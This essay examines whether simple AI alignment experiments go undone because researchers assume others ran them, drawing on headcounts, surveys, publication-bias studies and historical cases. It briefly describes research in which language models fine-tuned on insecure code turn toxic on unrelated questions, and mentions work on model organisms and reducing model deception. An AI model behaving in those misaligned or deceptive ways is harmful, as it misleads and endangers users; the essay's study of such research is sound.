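# Are simple alignment experiments left undone because researchers assume someone has already done them?

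## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Much of this work consists of experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these experiments need a large company's computers, but others need only one or two researchers, a few weeks and a modest budget. Some people in the field believe that valuable, cheap experiments go unrun because everyone assumes a competent field must have run them already.

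A 2025 experiment illustrates how simple such work can be. Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behave as helpful assistants and trained them a little further on examples of an assistant writing computer code with security holes. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper building on this work, reports that the models became toxic on general questions too, and that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, had no such effect.

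The extra training is called *fine-tuning*. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to what it reads. The developer first sets these weights in an expensive round of training on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a much smaller set of examples, until the model's output resembles the examples. Some developers sell this as a service, so an outsider can fine-tune a model without having a copy of its weights.

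Researchers also look inside models, and the easiest way to do so is with a *linear probe*. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. To test whether these carry information about truth, a researcher might record the activations *h* for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer. If the rule also works on statements she held back, then a weighted sum of the activations can distinguish true statements from false ones, at least for statements of that kind. This result doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

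A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can use it to compare two models, or one model before and after fine-tuning.

These tools combine easily. One could replace the insecure code with some other narrow material, run an honesty benchmark before and after training, and fit a probe to see what changed inside the model. Fifty sets of training examples, twenty benchmarks and ten models already make 10,000 possible experiments, and nobody will or should run most of them. The criticism of the field therefore has to be that good simple experiments are left undone.

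### The efficiency assumption

In an old joke, two economists are walking down the street when one sees a $20 bill on the ground and bends to pick it up. "Don't bother," says the other. "If it were real, someone would have taken it by now." The joke's target is the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the theory that prices in financial markets already reflect what traders know, so nobody can expect to beat the market by clever trading.

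Some researchers apply the same reasoning to science. The *efficiency assumption* is the belief that if an experiment were both easy and valuable, someone in the field would already have done it. A researcher who holds this belief and finds no report of the experiment she has in mind will conclude that it is harder or less valuable than it looks, or that someone ran it and she missed the report.

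This advice is often sensible and saves wasted effort, but it is sound only as long as enough other people ignore it. Bills disappear from pavements because some people do bend down to pick them up. If everyone on the street reasoned like the economist in the joke, the bill would stay there.

The complaint about undone experiments contains three statements:

1. Tractable and valuable experiments remain undone.
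2. Researchers believe that someone has already run them.
3. That belief is the reason they stay undone.

*Tractable* here means that a small team could do the experiment in weeks or months with existing tools. An *undone experiment* is one that existing tools allow but nobody has reported running. This includes experiments that a company ran and kept private, and failed experiments that nobody reported.

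The claim that such experiments exist is nearly trivial if one good example is enough, since at least one of 10,000 combinations is bound to be worth trying. It becomes a serious claim about the field if it means that there are many such experiments, or that important ones go unrun for years. An experiment's value is usually clear only after someone has run it, so the best evidence comes from useful experiments that people eventually ran but could have run much sooner.

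What researchers believe is a separate question, and answering it would require asking them. An experiment's absence from the literature doesn't show that they assume someone has done it, because it may be that nobody has thought of it. In that case, there is no false belief to correct, and someone has to come up with the idea.

The causal statement is the hardest to establish, because it can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose two hundred researchers wrongly believe that someone has already fitted a certain probe, but none of them has time to fit it in the next year. Correcting their belief would not get the experiment run. A fair test would be to announce that the experiment is undone and see whether anyone then runs it. If nobody does after it has been on a public list of open problems for two years, the belief was not what held it back. The cause might be a lack of people, too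 little credit for doing it, or a correct judgement that the result would not be worth much.

### Four beliefs behind "someone has done it"

The phrase "that must be solved already" can express at least four different beliefs, which require different checks and have different consequences for whether the experiment is still worth running.

The simplest way the belief could be true is that someone did the experiment and published it. This is the easiest to check, since a literature search will often settle it, though the search may miss earlier work that used different terms or reported the result in an appendix or a blog post. If the belief is correct, repeating the experiment is useful only as a replication, which may still be worthwhile if the original was small or used models that are now obsolete.

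Researchers may also assume that one of the large AI companies did the experiment privately. Outsiders usually cannot check this except by asking. The assumption is plausible, since people who work on making commercial models more honest, for example, learn things that they do not publish. But even if it is true, other researchers cannot build on the result or examine how the company obtained it, so a public version of the experiment may be worth almost as much as if the private one had never taken place.

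A researcher may also believe that someone ran the experiment, that it did not work, and that nobody reported it. From outside, such an *unpublished negative result* looks exactly like an experiment that nobody tried. This belief ought to discourage her most, because if it is true she should expect to fail as well. How much it should discourage her depends on when the attempt took place. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that the effect of insecure code was most pronounced in two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Someone who had tried the same thing on a model where the effect was weak might reasonably have given up, and would have been wrong about what the next model would do.

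Finally, a researcher may believe that someone is running the experiment now, and worry about being second. Two teams do sometimes reach the same result independently at about the same time, which can hurt a student who needs a publication. But a tractable experiment takes weeks or months, so if no result has appeared after a year or two, whoever was supposed to be working on it has probably stopped or never started.

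People seldom say which of the four they mean, and perhaps do not always know.

### Waiting time

The natural measure of a field's efficiency is the *waiting time* of its experiments, the time from when an experiment becomes feasible to when someone first reports its result. In an efficient field, valuable and tractable experiments should have short waiting times, perhaps a few months. If such experiments regularly go undone for years, the assumption that the field is efficient is unreliable, whatever the reason for the delay.

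Waiting time also has the advantage of not depending on anyone's memory of what they believed. Measuring it requires the date the experiment became feasible and the date it was first reported. The first report is usually easy to find, though a later search may turn up an earlier one. Deciding when the experiment became feasible takes more judgement. For the insecure-code experiment, one could count from when outsiders were first able to fine-tune a capable chat model, or only from when models were strong enough to show the effect clearly. The later start gives a shorter wait and makes the field look better, so anyone who quotes a waiting time should say which start they chose.

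An average waiting time based on completed experiments also leaves out those still undone. Only a minimum wait is known for these so far, and it grows every month. Since they may include the longest waits, the average will tend to make the field look faster than it is.

A little arithmetic shows what can lengthen a wait. Suppose that *n* people are in a position to run a given experiment, and that each of them independently has a small chance *p* of doing so in any one year. The expected waiting time is then roughly 1/(*np*) years. With 600 people and a chance of one in a thousand each, this comes to about 1.7 years. With 30 people it comes to 33 years. (The numbers are only for illustration. Real researchers talk to one another and follow fashions, so their choices are not independent.)

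A widespread false belief that the work is done makes *p* smaller, as does a general view that the result would be dull or a lack of career reward. A shortage of people makes *n* smaller. All of these produce the same long wait, so waiting times can show that good experiments went undone for a long time, but they can't show by themselves that a mistaken belief was the reason.

### How many people there are

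The most recent headcount of the whole field, from September 2025, is about 620 full-time equivalents (one full-time job, or two half-time ones) at 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research. This category includes alignment and neighbouring work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated the staff of each. The compiler's estimate for 2022 was about 300. A narrower definition, limited to direct work on aligning models and understanding their alignment, would probably leave a few hundred people.

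The total could be too high or too low. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, although one of the center's researchers put its technical staff at about 18. An undercount seems more likely, because the compiler's newer figures for past years are higher than the older ones, which suggests that people often work in the field for some time before anyone counts them.

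A newer figure covers the largest companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column by the online digest Mentat, gives her tally as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary also notes that the definition of a safety role is missing. Alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, content moderation and policy are different jobs.

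OpenAI is an example of how much the definition matters. The 2025 headcount has 15 people there, while Mentat cites reports of around 200. Six months of hiring could hardly account for the gap, and it is more likely that the two figures cover different kinds of work. It would be a mistake to add them together, or to treat 373 as the number of people at these companies who might run an alignment experiment.

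The field looks larger when measured by papers instead of people. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, about 8% of their total, according to a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Even if the search missed some links, many people who write safety papers must be missing from any headcount of safety organisations. AI safety research fellowships also expect to add 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though many are quite junior.

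These researchers are spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Five were on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. The insecure-code experiment is closely related to work on model organisms. Conference papers certainly understate the amount of that work, since much safety work appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. Still, the *n* that determines how long such an experiment goes undone is much smaller than the number of researchers in the field, because it includes only those who know the topic, have access to a suitable model, and are free to start something new.

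## The case that simple experiments are being missed

In 2023, an alignment researcher recalled that people used to commonly believe only a genius could make progress in the field. The researcher thought this belief still led people to overcomplicate their work, even though many recent advances had come from simple methods, such as detecting lies with a linear probe or steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The researcher ended the essay by warning readers not to assume that others had already searched thoroughly for easy approaches.

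The author gave two reasons why simple methods might work so well. Neural networks, including language models, seem to store much of their information in nearly linear form, so even a crude tool like a linear probe can read it. Models had also become capable enough to do part of the research, for instance by describing what the components of another model respond to.

Both are reasons to expect more successes from simple experiments, but neither shows that the field was slow. An experiment that needs a capable model can't be run until someone has trained that model, so any delay should be counted from then. The author's examples are also all experiments that people ran and that worked. Without knowing how many simple ideas failed, or how long each successful experiment had been feasible before someone ran it, we can't tell whether the field overlooks easy experiments or picks them up promptly.

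Hindsight makes this harder still. One of the results awed the author, who later retraced how someone might have arrived at it and found that each step followed naturally from the one before. This may mean that many such ideas are within reach, or only that problems look easier once they are solved. Even a simple method can take a lot of work to carry out. The author warned that any of these projects would take a massive amount, so some may not have been tractable for a small team.

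The author accepted the efficiency assumption for one part of the field, the abstract theory of how agents reason and choose, because people would probably have already found any simple solutions that were easy to find. The assumption is probably more reliable there because anyone could have worked on those questions for years with pencil and paper, while each new generation of models makes new experiments possible. It should therefore be least reliable just after new tools arrive.

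### Why research may not correct itself as markets do

Some critics of academia argue that a better theory replaces an old one only when most people in the field recognise that it is better, and they may lack the mathematics to do so. In a market, by contrast, a firm's better and cheaper mousetrap can replace the old ones even if most mousetrap makers never noticed the opportunity. The few researchers who understand a fatal flaw in a theory can point it out, but their colleagues hear arguments for and against theories all the time, so the objection may not stand out. An outsider can therefore sometimes do better than the consensus of a field without being better than its best members.

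Others object that mousetraps don't sell on merit either, because shoppers can't tell which trap catches 10% more mice, and established brands have the marketing and supply chains. The contrast is clearer with a stock exchange. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can bet against it, which pushes the price down, but nobody can make money by betting against a theory in this way.

For experiments, though, the comparison with markets points partly the other way, because one person or a small team can run an experiment, while a theory needs a majority to adopt it. A researcher who doubts that anyone has fitted a certain probe can fit it herself, whatever her colleagues believe. In that respect, an undone experiment is more like the $20 bill than like a neglected theory. The argument about theories better explains how a field can ignore a good result after it is published. Whether anyone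 runs the experiment in the first place depends on what they gain from it.

A 2017 distinction separates *inexploitable* systems from *adequate* ones. A system is inexploitable if nobody can easily get more than others of what its members compete for, such as money or fame. It is adequate at a task if its members have already taken the obvious, easy opportunities to do that task. A system can be inexploitable but inadequate. In an overheated housing market, for example, prices may be predictably too high, but a sceptic can't profit from this because there is no way to bet against an individual house.

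The same can happen in research. Suppose that researchers take on any project they can see that promises at least two citations per day of work, and that funders pay for any project that brings them enough prestige per dollar. A 40-day experiment that earns 80 citations will get done if it also makes the funder look good, but a 40-day experiment that earns five citations and saves many lives will not. Everyone is working hard, and the useful experiment stays undone even though they can all see it. A single altruistic researcher can fix the problem if only the researchers' incentives are at fault. But if the funders' incentives are wrong too, that researcher won't get the money, and an altruistic funder won't find anyone qualified to do the work.

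This model explains the neglect of expensive work better than the neglect of cheap experiments. An experiment that needs only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing may not require persuading a funder, so it can get done if one researcher is willing to give up some credit. But that researcher still needs a salary. One member of the field reported that most people they talk to have their own research ideas but believe they must fit someone else's picture of alignment research to get paid. The writer thought, but wasn't sure, that this belief was correct except for people with unusual communication skills or connections.

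Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew the 2017 distinction, also applied it at home when his wife had winter depression. The standard treatment is to sit in front of a 10,000-lux lamp for half an hour, and about half of patients don't respond to it. Yudkowsky wondered whether far more light would help and found no report that anyone had tried it. He hung about 130 bright LED bulbs around the apartment, and his wife mostly recovered.

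One recovery is little evidence that the treatment works, but the author's reasoning is instructive. The author found no test of the idea in an online search or, later, in a $6 second-hand volume of papers on the condition, yet still saw only about a 50% chance that no researcher had ever tried it. The author thought the gap probably existed because academics get little reward for unusual ideas, not because of a mistaken belief. The essay's general claim is that when something like this goes undone, there is usually a deeper reason than that nobody thought of it.

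### More possible steps than people

Easy experiments could also go undone by chance, even if the incentives were good. Participants in forum discussions about overlooked ideas have argued that research has an enormous number of possible next steps, most of them difficult, and that nobody knows a reliable way to find the ones that are both simple and useful. On this view, finding an easy step is often harder than carrying out a difficult one, so specialists choose a rough direction, try steps more or less at random, and succeed whenever a step is within their ability. Years later, a field can have a series of difficult achievements while easier ones nearby remain undone.

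This *sparse-search argument* explains less if researchers are good at choosing experiments. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 possible experiments in the earlier example are valuable, and that 200 researchers each run two experiments a year without knowing what the others have picked. If they choose at random, they will run about 4 of the valuable experiments in a year. If they are ten times as likely to pick a given valuable experiment as a given worthless one, they will run about 31. If they are a hundred times as likely, they will run about 87. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument works only if researchers are fairly bad at recognising good simple experiments in advance.

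A favourite example is backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that the simple networks of the time could not learn an elementary function, and research on neural networks stalled. The solution was to use several layers and train them with what is, in hindsight, ordinary calculus. One writer said that if he had not known the history, he would probably have guessed that this step took a couple of hours, or three days at most.

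The modern form of backpropagation existed by 1970 but was not applied to neural networks until 1982. For those twelve years, the only step left was to notice that a method from one field would solve a problem in another, and a sparse search could easily miss that kind of connection.

If chance is the explanation, announcing that an experiment is undone might still help, but only because it would give people the idea.

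### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy, bases its research programme on similar reasoning. It says the space of plausible research directions is "vast and mostly unexplored", while talent and funding go to a few agendas that most of the field agrees on. It therefore tries many unpopular ideas, each with a small chance of success.

If each of *m* neglected approaches has an independent chance *p* of turning out to be crucial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With 100 approaches and a 1% chance each, that is 63%. But nobody knows *p*, and if it is 0.1%, the answer falls to about 10%. The approaches may not be independent either, since a hundred ideas that share one mistaken assumption about future AI systems could all fail together.

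Few of these projects are simple experiments. The company's ten ideas from 2023 included mapping human values with brain-computer interfaces and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an outside summary of the programme, estimates its staff at about 15 full-time equivalents and says it prioritises methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. One of the programme's papers comes closer to a simple experiment. It tests self-other overlap, a training method that makes a model's internal representations of itself and others more alike, in the hope of making it less deceptive. Still, a shortage of work on whole research directions does not mean that people are missing easy experiments within the popular ones.

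### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

The company has also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong, a web forum popular in the field. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would respond.

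Respondents most often answered "somewhat disagree" to the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They also generally doubted that current research covers the plausible approaches well.

AE Studio now puts the share of alignment researchers who expect current techniques to succeed before AGI arrives at under 10%. An earlier version of its website linked that figure to this survey. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because a five-point scale has a middle option.

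Opinion may also have shifted since 2024. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. These are only two people, but they are a reason not to assume the survey still describes the field.

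The sample was large for a field that probably had between 300 and 620 people at the time, but the respondents selected themselves. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant for alignment work. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the sample either did not qualify or did not choose a charity. One critic suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and less involved in the field. The company replied that about 80% had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. AE Studio also has an interest in the result, since doubts about mainstream research are a reason to support its own programme.

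No reported question covered whether respondents had ever dropped an idea because they assumed someone had already tried it. The question about coverage concerned approaches, which are much broader than experiments. Berg and colleagues say that the neglected approaches they favour would mostly count as theory, which was unpopular with respondents. The respondents' favourites were interpretability and evaluations (tests of how models behave and what they can do), and many of the simple experiments in dispute belong to these two areas.

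If anything, the answers are evidence against a widespread belief that the work is already done. People who think their field covers its subject poorly have no general reason to assume that someone has already run an experiment they think of. They might still assume it in a particular case, just as a passer-by can have a low opinion of the fire brigade and still assume that someone has called it.

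The survey shows that alignment researchers can be wrong about one another's views. They predicted that their colleagues would expect AGI within five years, when most did not. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report on the same data, adds that researchers were more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than their colleagues had predicted. But they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, which is closer to knowing what others are working on.

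*Science advances one funeral at a time*, a short essay, argues that many people who want to help solve alignment move into established areas because they also want to advance professionally. They do so even though most alignment researchers in a poll by the essay's authors doubted that such work would solve the core problems in time. If this is right, these people already know that other work is going undone, and telling them so would change little.

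### The impression that plenty of people are working on it

Another essay from 2023 comes closest to first-hand testimony about a mistaken belief. Its author wrote that it is easy to think from a distance that plenty of people work on the safety of advanced AI, and admitted to having thought so a couple of years earlier. The author found plausible someone else's estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, and compared it with perhaps 100,000 or more people working on machine learning. The OpenAI team working on how to align AI systems more capable than people had about seven members.

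The author was also unimpressed by the research itself. Much of it seemed to be theory with little connection to real models, and much of the rest seemed to be techniques that would predictably fail on more capable systems. The author still thought the problem was solvable, and wanted many more machine-learning researchers to test ideas on existing models.

The field has roughly doubled in size since then. The impression the author described was also an outsider's view of the whole field. It might stop someone from becoming an alignment researcher, which would leave fewer people to run any given experiment. That is different from a researcher dropping an experiment she has in mind because she assumes someone has already done it.

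Most of these arguments support the claim that valuable simple experiments remain undone. The 2023 list of simple successes makes this plausible, and bad incentives and sparse search both explain how it could happen. The claim that researchers assume someone has already run these experiments has much less support. It rests mainly on the 2023 warning against this assumption and on one author's memory of an outsider's impression, while AE Studio's respondents mostly thought the field had large gaps. Hardly any of the arguments support the claim that this assumption keeps the experiments from being run. Poor rewards and chance would leave experiments undone even if every researcher knew what the others had tried.

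## The case that undone experiments are usually undone for a reason

Perhaps if an easy experiment were worth doing, someone would usually have done it already. In 2021 a researcher in natural language processing (NLP) argued that people have already solved most of the problems that are both important and solvable. On this view, an open problem is like a profitable trade. Researchers hurry to take any opening they see, because once someone publishes the solution, nobody else can publish the same paper.

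The author's example was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It beat the previous best results on the standard NLP benchmarks, and researchers could apply it to many other language problems with little extra work. They raced to be first, and by the author's account they had used up all the straightforward applications by the middle of 2019. The obvious BERT experiments were therefore done within about a year of the model's release.

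The author concluded from this, as a rule of thumb, that a fairly obvious idea probably has a catch if the tools for it have existed for three years or more. An idea is more promising if its tools are only a few months old, if it needs data or resources that nobody else has, or if it depends on a rare combination of insights. The author also conceded that experts see more openings than outsiders do. A specialist in a subject that only a handful of people understand will sometimes be right to think she has found something everyone missed, but a non-expert who thinks so is almost certainly wrong.

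Applying the three-year rule to alignment requires deciding what counts as the tool. Linear probes are much older than three years, but a model released last spring is not, so an obvious probing experiment on that model might pass the rule. A new model should only count as a new tool, though, if there is some reason to expect it to behave differently from older ones. Sometimes there is, since the insecure-code effect was much clearer in some models than in others.

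BERT also had advantages that most alignment experiments lack. Anyone could download it, thousands of people worked on language problems, and a better score on a well-known benchmark was enough for a paper. The author first claimed that most solvable problems are already solved, then narrowed the claim to important problems after a reader objected that many easy questions stay open because no research community values the answer. The author then admitted to seeing many small gaps in their own area, such as minor adjustments to an existing method. These stay open because the result wouldn't be publishable whether it was positive or negative. An alignment experiment could be unpublishable for the same reason and still be valuable.

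### Looking for work that nobody is doing

Holden Karnofsky came to a milder version of this view through his work at GiveWell, which he co-founded and which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. In *Broad market efficiency*, a 2013 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that he had expected donors to favour projects with good stories and leave many excellent but unglamorous ones unfunded. Instead he found that the programmes with the best evidence could often attract major funders.

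In 2012 GiveWell's best guess at a promising but ignored area was meta-research, the study of how research is done and how to improve it. Its staff could not identify any major foundation working on it. When they looked more closely, they found several interested funders and learned that other foundations were funding such projects but categorizing them by the field of the research. Even asteroid detection was receiving tens of millions of dollars, though Karnofsky's sources had suggested asteroid impacts as a neglected risk.

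Karnofsky concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignores. People want recognition for doing good, and many look for neglected work, so they fill a lot of gaps without anyone planning it. But he thought donors still gave too little to many areas, and he saw no substitute for "the legwork of figuring out who's working on them".

His evidence is about whole areas, and an area can have several funders while most of its useful experiments remain undone. Brian Tomasik, a reader, similarly commented that someone has probably looked at any topic you pick but may not have studied it enough. Still, GiveWell's mistake about meta-research is a useful warning. Its staff thought nobody was doing the work when several people were, which is the opposite of the mistake alignment researchers supposedly make.

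In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied similar reasoning to alignment, remarking that AI laboratories will do the simple versions of many alignment ideas by default. The laboratories have the models and a commercial reason to make them behave well. If he is right, an outsider who runs a simple experiment may only bring the result forward by a few months. But his remark is a prediction, and it leaves open how long the laboratories will take and whether they will publish what they find.

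### Failures that nobody reports

The strongest reason to be wary of an obvious experiment that seems undone is that someone may have run it, got a negative result, and not published it. Lee (2026) points out in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that a researcher who repeats such an experiment may never learn that it had already failed.

Measuring how often this happens requires a list of experiments compiled before anyone knew the results. Social scientists have such a list because a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation runs experiments for researchers and records each one. According to Pacific Standard's *When Science Finds Nothing, It Often Publishes Nothing*, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits used these records to find out which experiments had worked and what the researchers had done with the results. The bias against null results, meaning results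 that fail to support the hypothesis, seemed to come mainly from the researchers. According to Lee's summary of the study, about two-thirds of the null results were never written up, so no journal had the chance to reject them.

Lee also cites a comparison from psychology, where some journals accept a study based on its plan and promise to publish it whatever the result. Of 71 such studies, 44% had a positive result, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Part of the gap may be due to researchers choosing riskier hypotheses when publication is guaranteed, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

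Machine learning has no comparable list. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue for publishing more negative results and note that registering experiments before running them has not caught on there. They write that researchers quickly abandon a new method when it fails to beat the best existing one, because they don't expect to get it published, and that others then spend time and computing power on the same failure. They argue from experience in the field and don't count how many failures go unpublished.

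The best measurements come from research far from alignment, on using machine learning to solve partial differential equations. These equations describe, among other things, how fluids flow. Engineers have standard numerical methods for solving them, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, took a random sample of papers on this topic. Of the 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

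That alone could mean the methods nearly always work. The study therefore compared two groups of papers on fluid equations: 76 claiming that a neural network was faster or needed less computation than a standard method, and a random sample of 60 using a technique known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. If researchers reported speed regardless of how it turned out, both groups should have mentioned it about equally often. Instead, 80% of the first group mentioned speed in the abstract, compared with 8% of the second, and only 12% of the second group mentioned it anywhere in the paper.

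Many of the missing failures were therefore unfavourable comparisons left out of published papers. Some published successes were doubtful too. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favourable papers had compared their network with a weak version of the standard method. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger version, the standard method won seven. A newcomer who had found those papers and decided that the question was settled would have been wrong in most cases.

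The paper presents its findings as evidence of biased reporting, but not as proof. It is also unknown whether alignment researchers behave the same way, but someone who fine-tunes a model on odd material and sees no change in its general behaviour has much the same reason to move on without reporting it as someone whose equation solver turns out to be slow.

Sharing null results looks more common in a survey of 11,069 researchers that the publisher Springer Nature ran between November 2024 and January 2025. *Current practices in sharing null results* reports that 53% had worked on a project with mostly or only null results. Among respondents who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them or tried to, and 25% never had. This is compatible with the earlier finding that two-thirds of null results go unwritten, because that study counted experiments and the survey counted people. A researcher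 who told a colleague about one null result and never shared nine others would be included in the 68%.

Only 30% of them had submitted a null result to a journal and 6% had posted one as a preprint, while 32% had told other researchers directly. Researchers who know one another can therefore hear of a null result that a newcomer searching the literature never finds. The survey had no separate category for computer science, but in engineering and materials science, 36% had never shared a null result. According to the survey's *Appendices*, people with strong feelings about null results may have been more likely to answer.

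Researchers may be leaving some null results unpublished unnecessarily. According to *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, another part of the same report, 82% of respondents thought journals were less likely to accept null results, yet 58% of those who had submitted a paper based on them said it had been accepted. Researchers probably submit their most convincing null results, so the rest might be accepted less often.

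Even a researcher who wants to report a failure may find it hard to say what failed. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), written as a dialogue, one speaker objects that negative results in NLP are much harder to establish than positive ones. If a model becomes more honest after fine-tuning, one careful demonstration can show that the technique works, at least in that setting. If the model doesn't improve, the cause might be the training data, the choice of model, the number of training steps or a mistake in the code. Lee sorts failures into three categories: those where the method was flawed, those where a sound experiment found no effect, and those where nobody can tell which happened.

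An abandoned two-week attempt will usually belong to the third category, which weakens the argument from hidden failures. Such attempts may well be common, but a hurried attempt is weak evidence about whether a more careful version would work. A lack of published results is also a bad sign only to the extent that people were likely to have tried the idea.

### Two ideas that waited for decades

The most detailed objection to the 2021 essay came from a statistician who had worked on both of his main counterexamples. The details identify him as Radford Neal, whose web page for his decoding software gives the same history of one of the counterexamples (Neal, 2012).

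His first example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. Physicists invented it in the early 1950s. It suits Bayesian statistics, which uses data to update the probabilities of different values of an unknown quantity. A statistician multiplies the initial probability of each possible value by the probability of the data if that value were correct. She must then divide each product by the sum of them all to get probabilities, and that sum is usually too hard to compute when there are many unknowns.

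The physicists' method doesn't need the total because each step uses only the ratio of two products, and the total cancels out. In its simplest form, a program starts at one value and proposes a small random change. If the new value has a larger product, the program moves there. If the new product is only 30% as large, the program moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays put. Over a long run, the program visits each value in proportion to its probability.

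Bayesian statisticians did not take this up until around 1990. Neal saw no reason they could not have applied the methods of the 1950s directly to many of their problems. Few statisticians had access to a computer then, so a fairer starting date might be 1970, when a leading statistics journal published a more general version of the method. Even from that date they took about twenty years, during which engineers and computer scientists began using the method for their own problems.

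His other example concerns error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information almost without error. He also proved that codes can get as close to this limit as one likes, but he didn't show how to build practical ones. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented codes in which each check requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The decoder repeatedly uses the checks to revise its estimate of each bit.

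For many years afterwards, according to Neal, standard textbooks said that practical codes were unlikely to come close to Shannon's limit. In 1996 he and David MacKay showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes came very close. Turbo codes, another family, had done about as well a few years earlier. MacKay (1999) wrote in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* that Gallager's codes "appear to have been largely forgotten, in spite of their excellent properties". Decoding them would have strained the computers of the 1960s, which may account for some of the delay, but Neal thought there had been no good reason not to investigate them.

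On his account, neither delay came from a belief that someone had already done the work. He thought the physicists' method reached statistics late because nobody who knew what it could do also knew where Bayesian calculations got stuck, not because any statistician had considered it and rejected it. In the case of the codes, researchers mistakenly believed they couldn't expect to do much better than the codes already under study, and they could meanwhile publish any number of papers on variations of those.

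Researchers did not always adopt an improvement even after it was published. In 1992 Neal began training neural networks with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that physicists had invented in 1987. He showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods, gave conference talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis. Other statisticians made little use of it until after he reviewed it again in 2010.

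The essay's author replied that efficiency holds better for incremental research than for groundbreaking ideas, and gave neural networks as another exception. The tools for their recent advances had existed for some time, but before 2010 few people expected such networks to work. The author still maintained that for almost any paper at the two main NLP conferences, someone else would have published something very similar within one or two years if that paper had not appeared.

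This reply makes the three-year rule hard to test. The author had already exempted ideas that need a rare combination of insights, and using a physicist's method in statistics could count as one, though Neal thought it was "obviously worth a try". If every overlooked success is judged not to have been obvious, no example can count against the rule. But Neal's examples, like the 2023 list of simple successes in alignment, leave out the equally old ideas that were rightly neglected.

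Neal also doubted that quick follow-up work is a sign of health. He said researchers sometimes rush to an idea because it is easy to write papers about, while messier but more useful work goes undone because it does less for their careers.

Simple alignment experiments fall on both sides of the author's distinction. Replacing the insecure code with another kind of narrow training material is incremental, so by the author's reasoning someone will do it within a year or two. The original experiment is harder to place because it used ordinary fine-tuning, but someone had to think of asking the model about anything other than code.

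## The case that the cause is too few people or the wrong targets

Useful alignment work could go undone even if nobody assumed that someone had already done it. Researchers may know what is missing but have no time to do it. Or they may spend too much time on easy problems. In that case, the neglected work is mostly hard, and a call for more simple experiments would take even more time away from it.

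### More ideas than people

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They point out that an hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement more. For this reason, they built AI agents to do research, and the agents outperformed human researchers on one test problem.

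The Anthropic staff who describe researchers as scarce have some incentive to do so, because they have just built a substitute for researchers. They are also talking about research directions, which are broader than single experiments. Still, Anthropic can hire more easily than most organisations, so if it has too few researchers, smaller groups probably do too.

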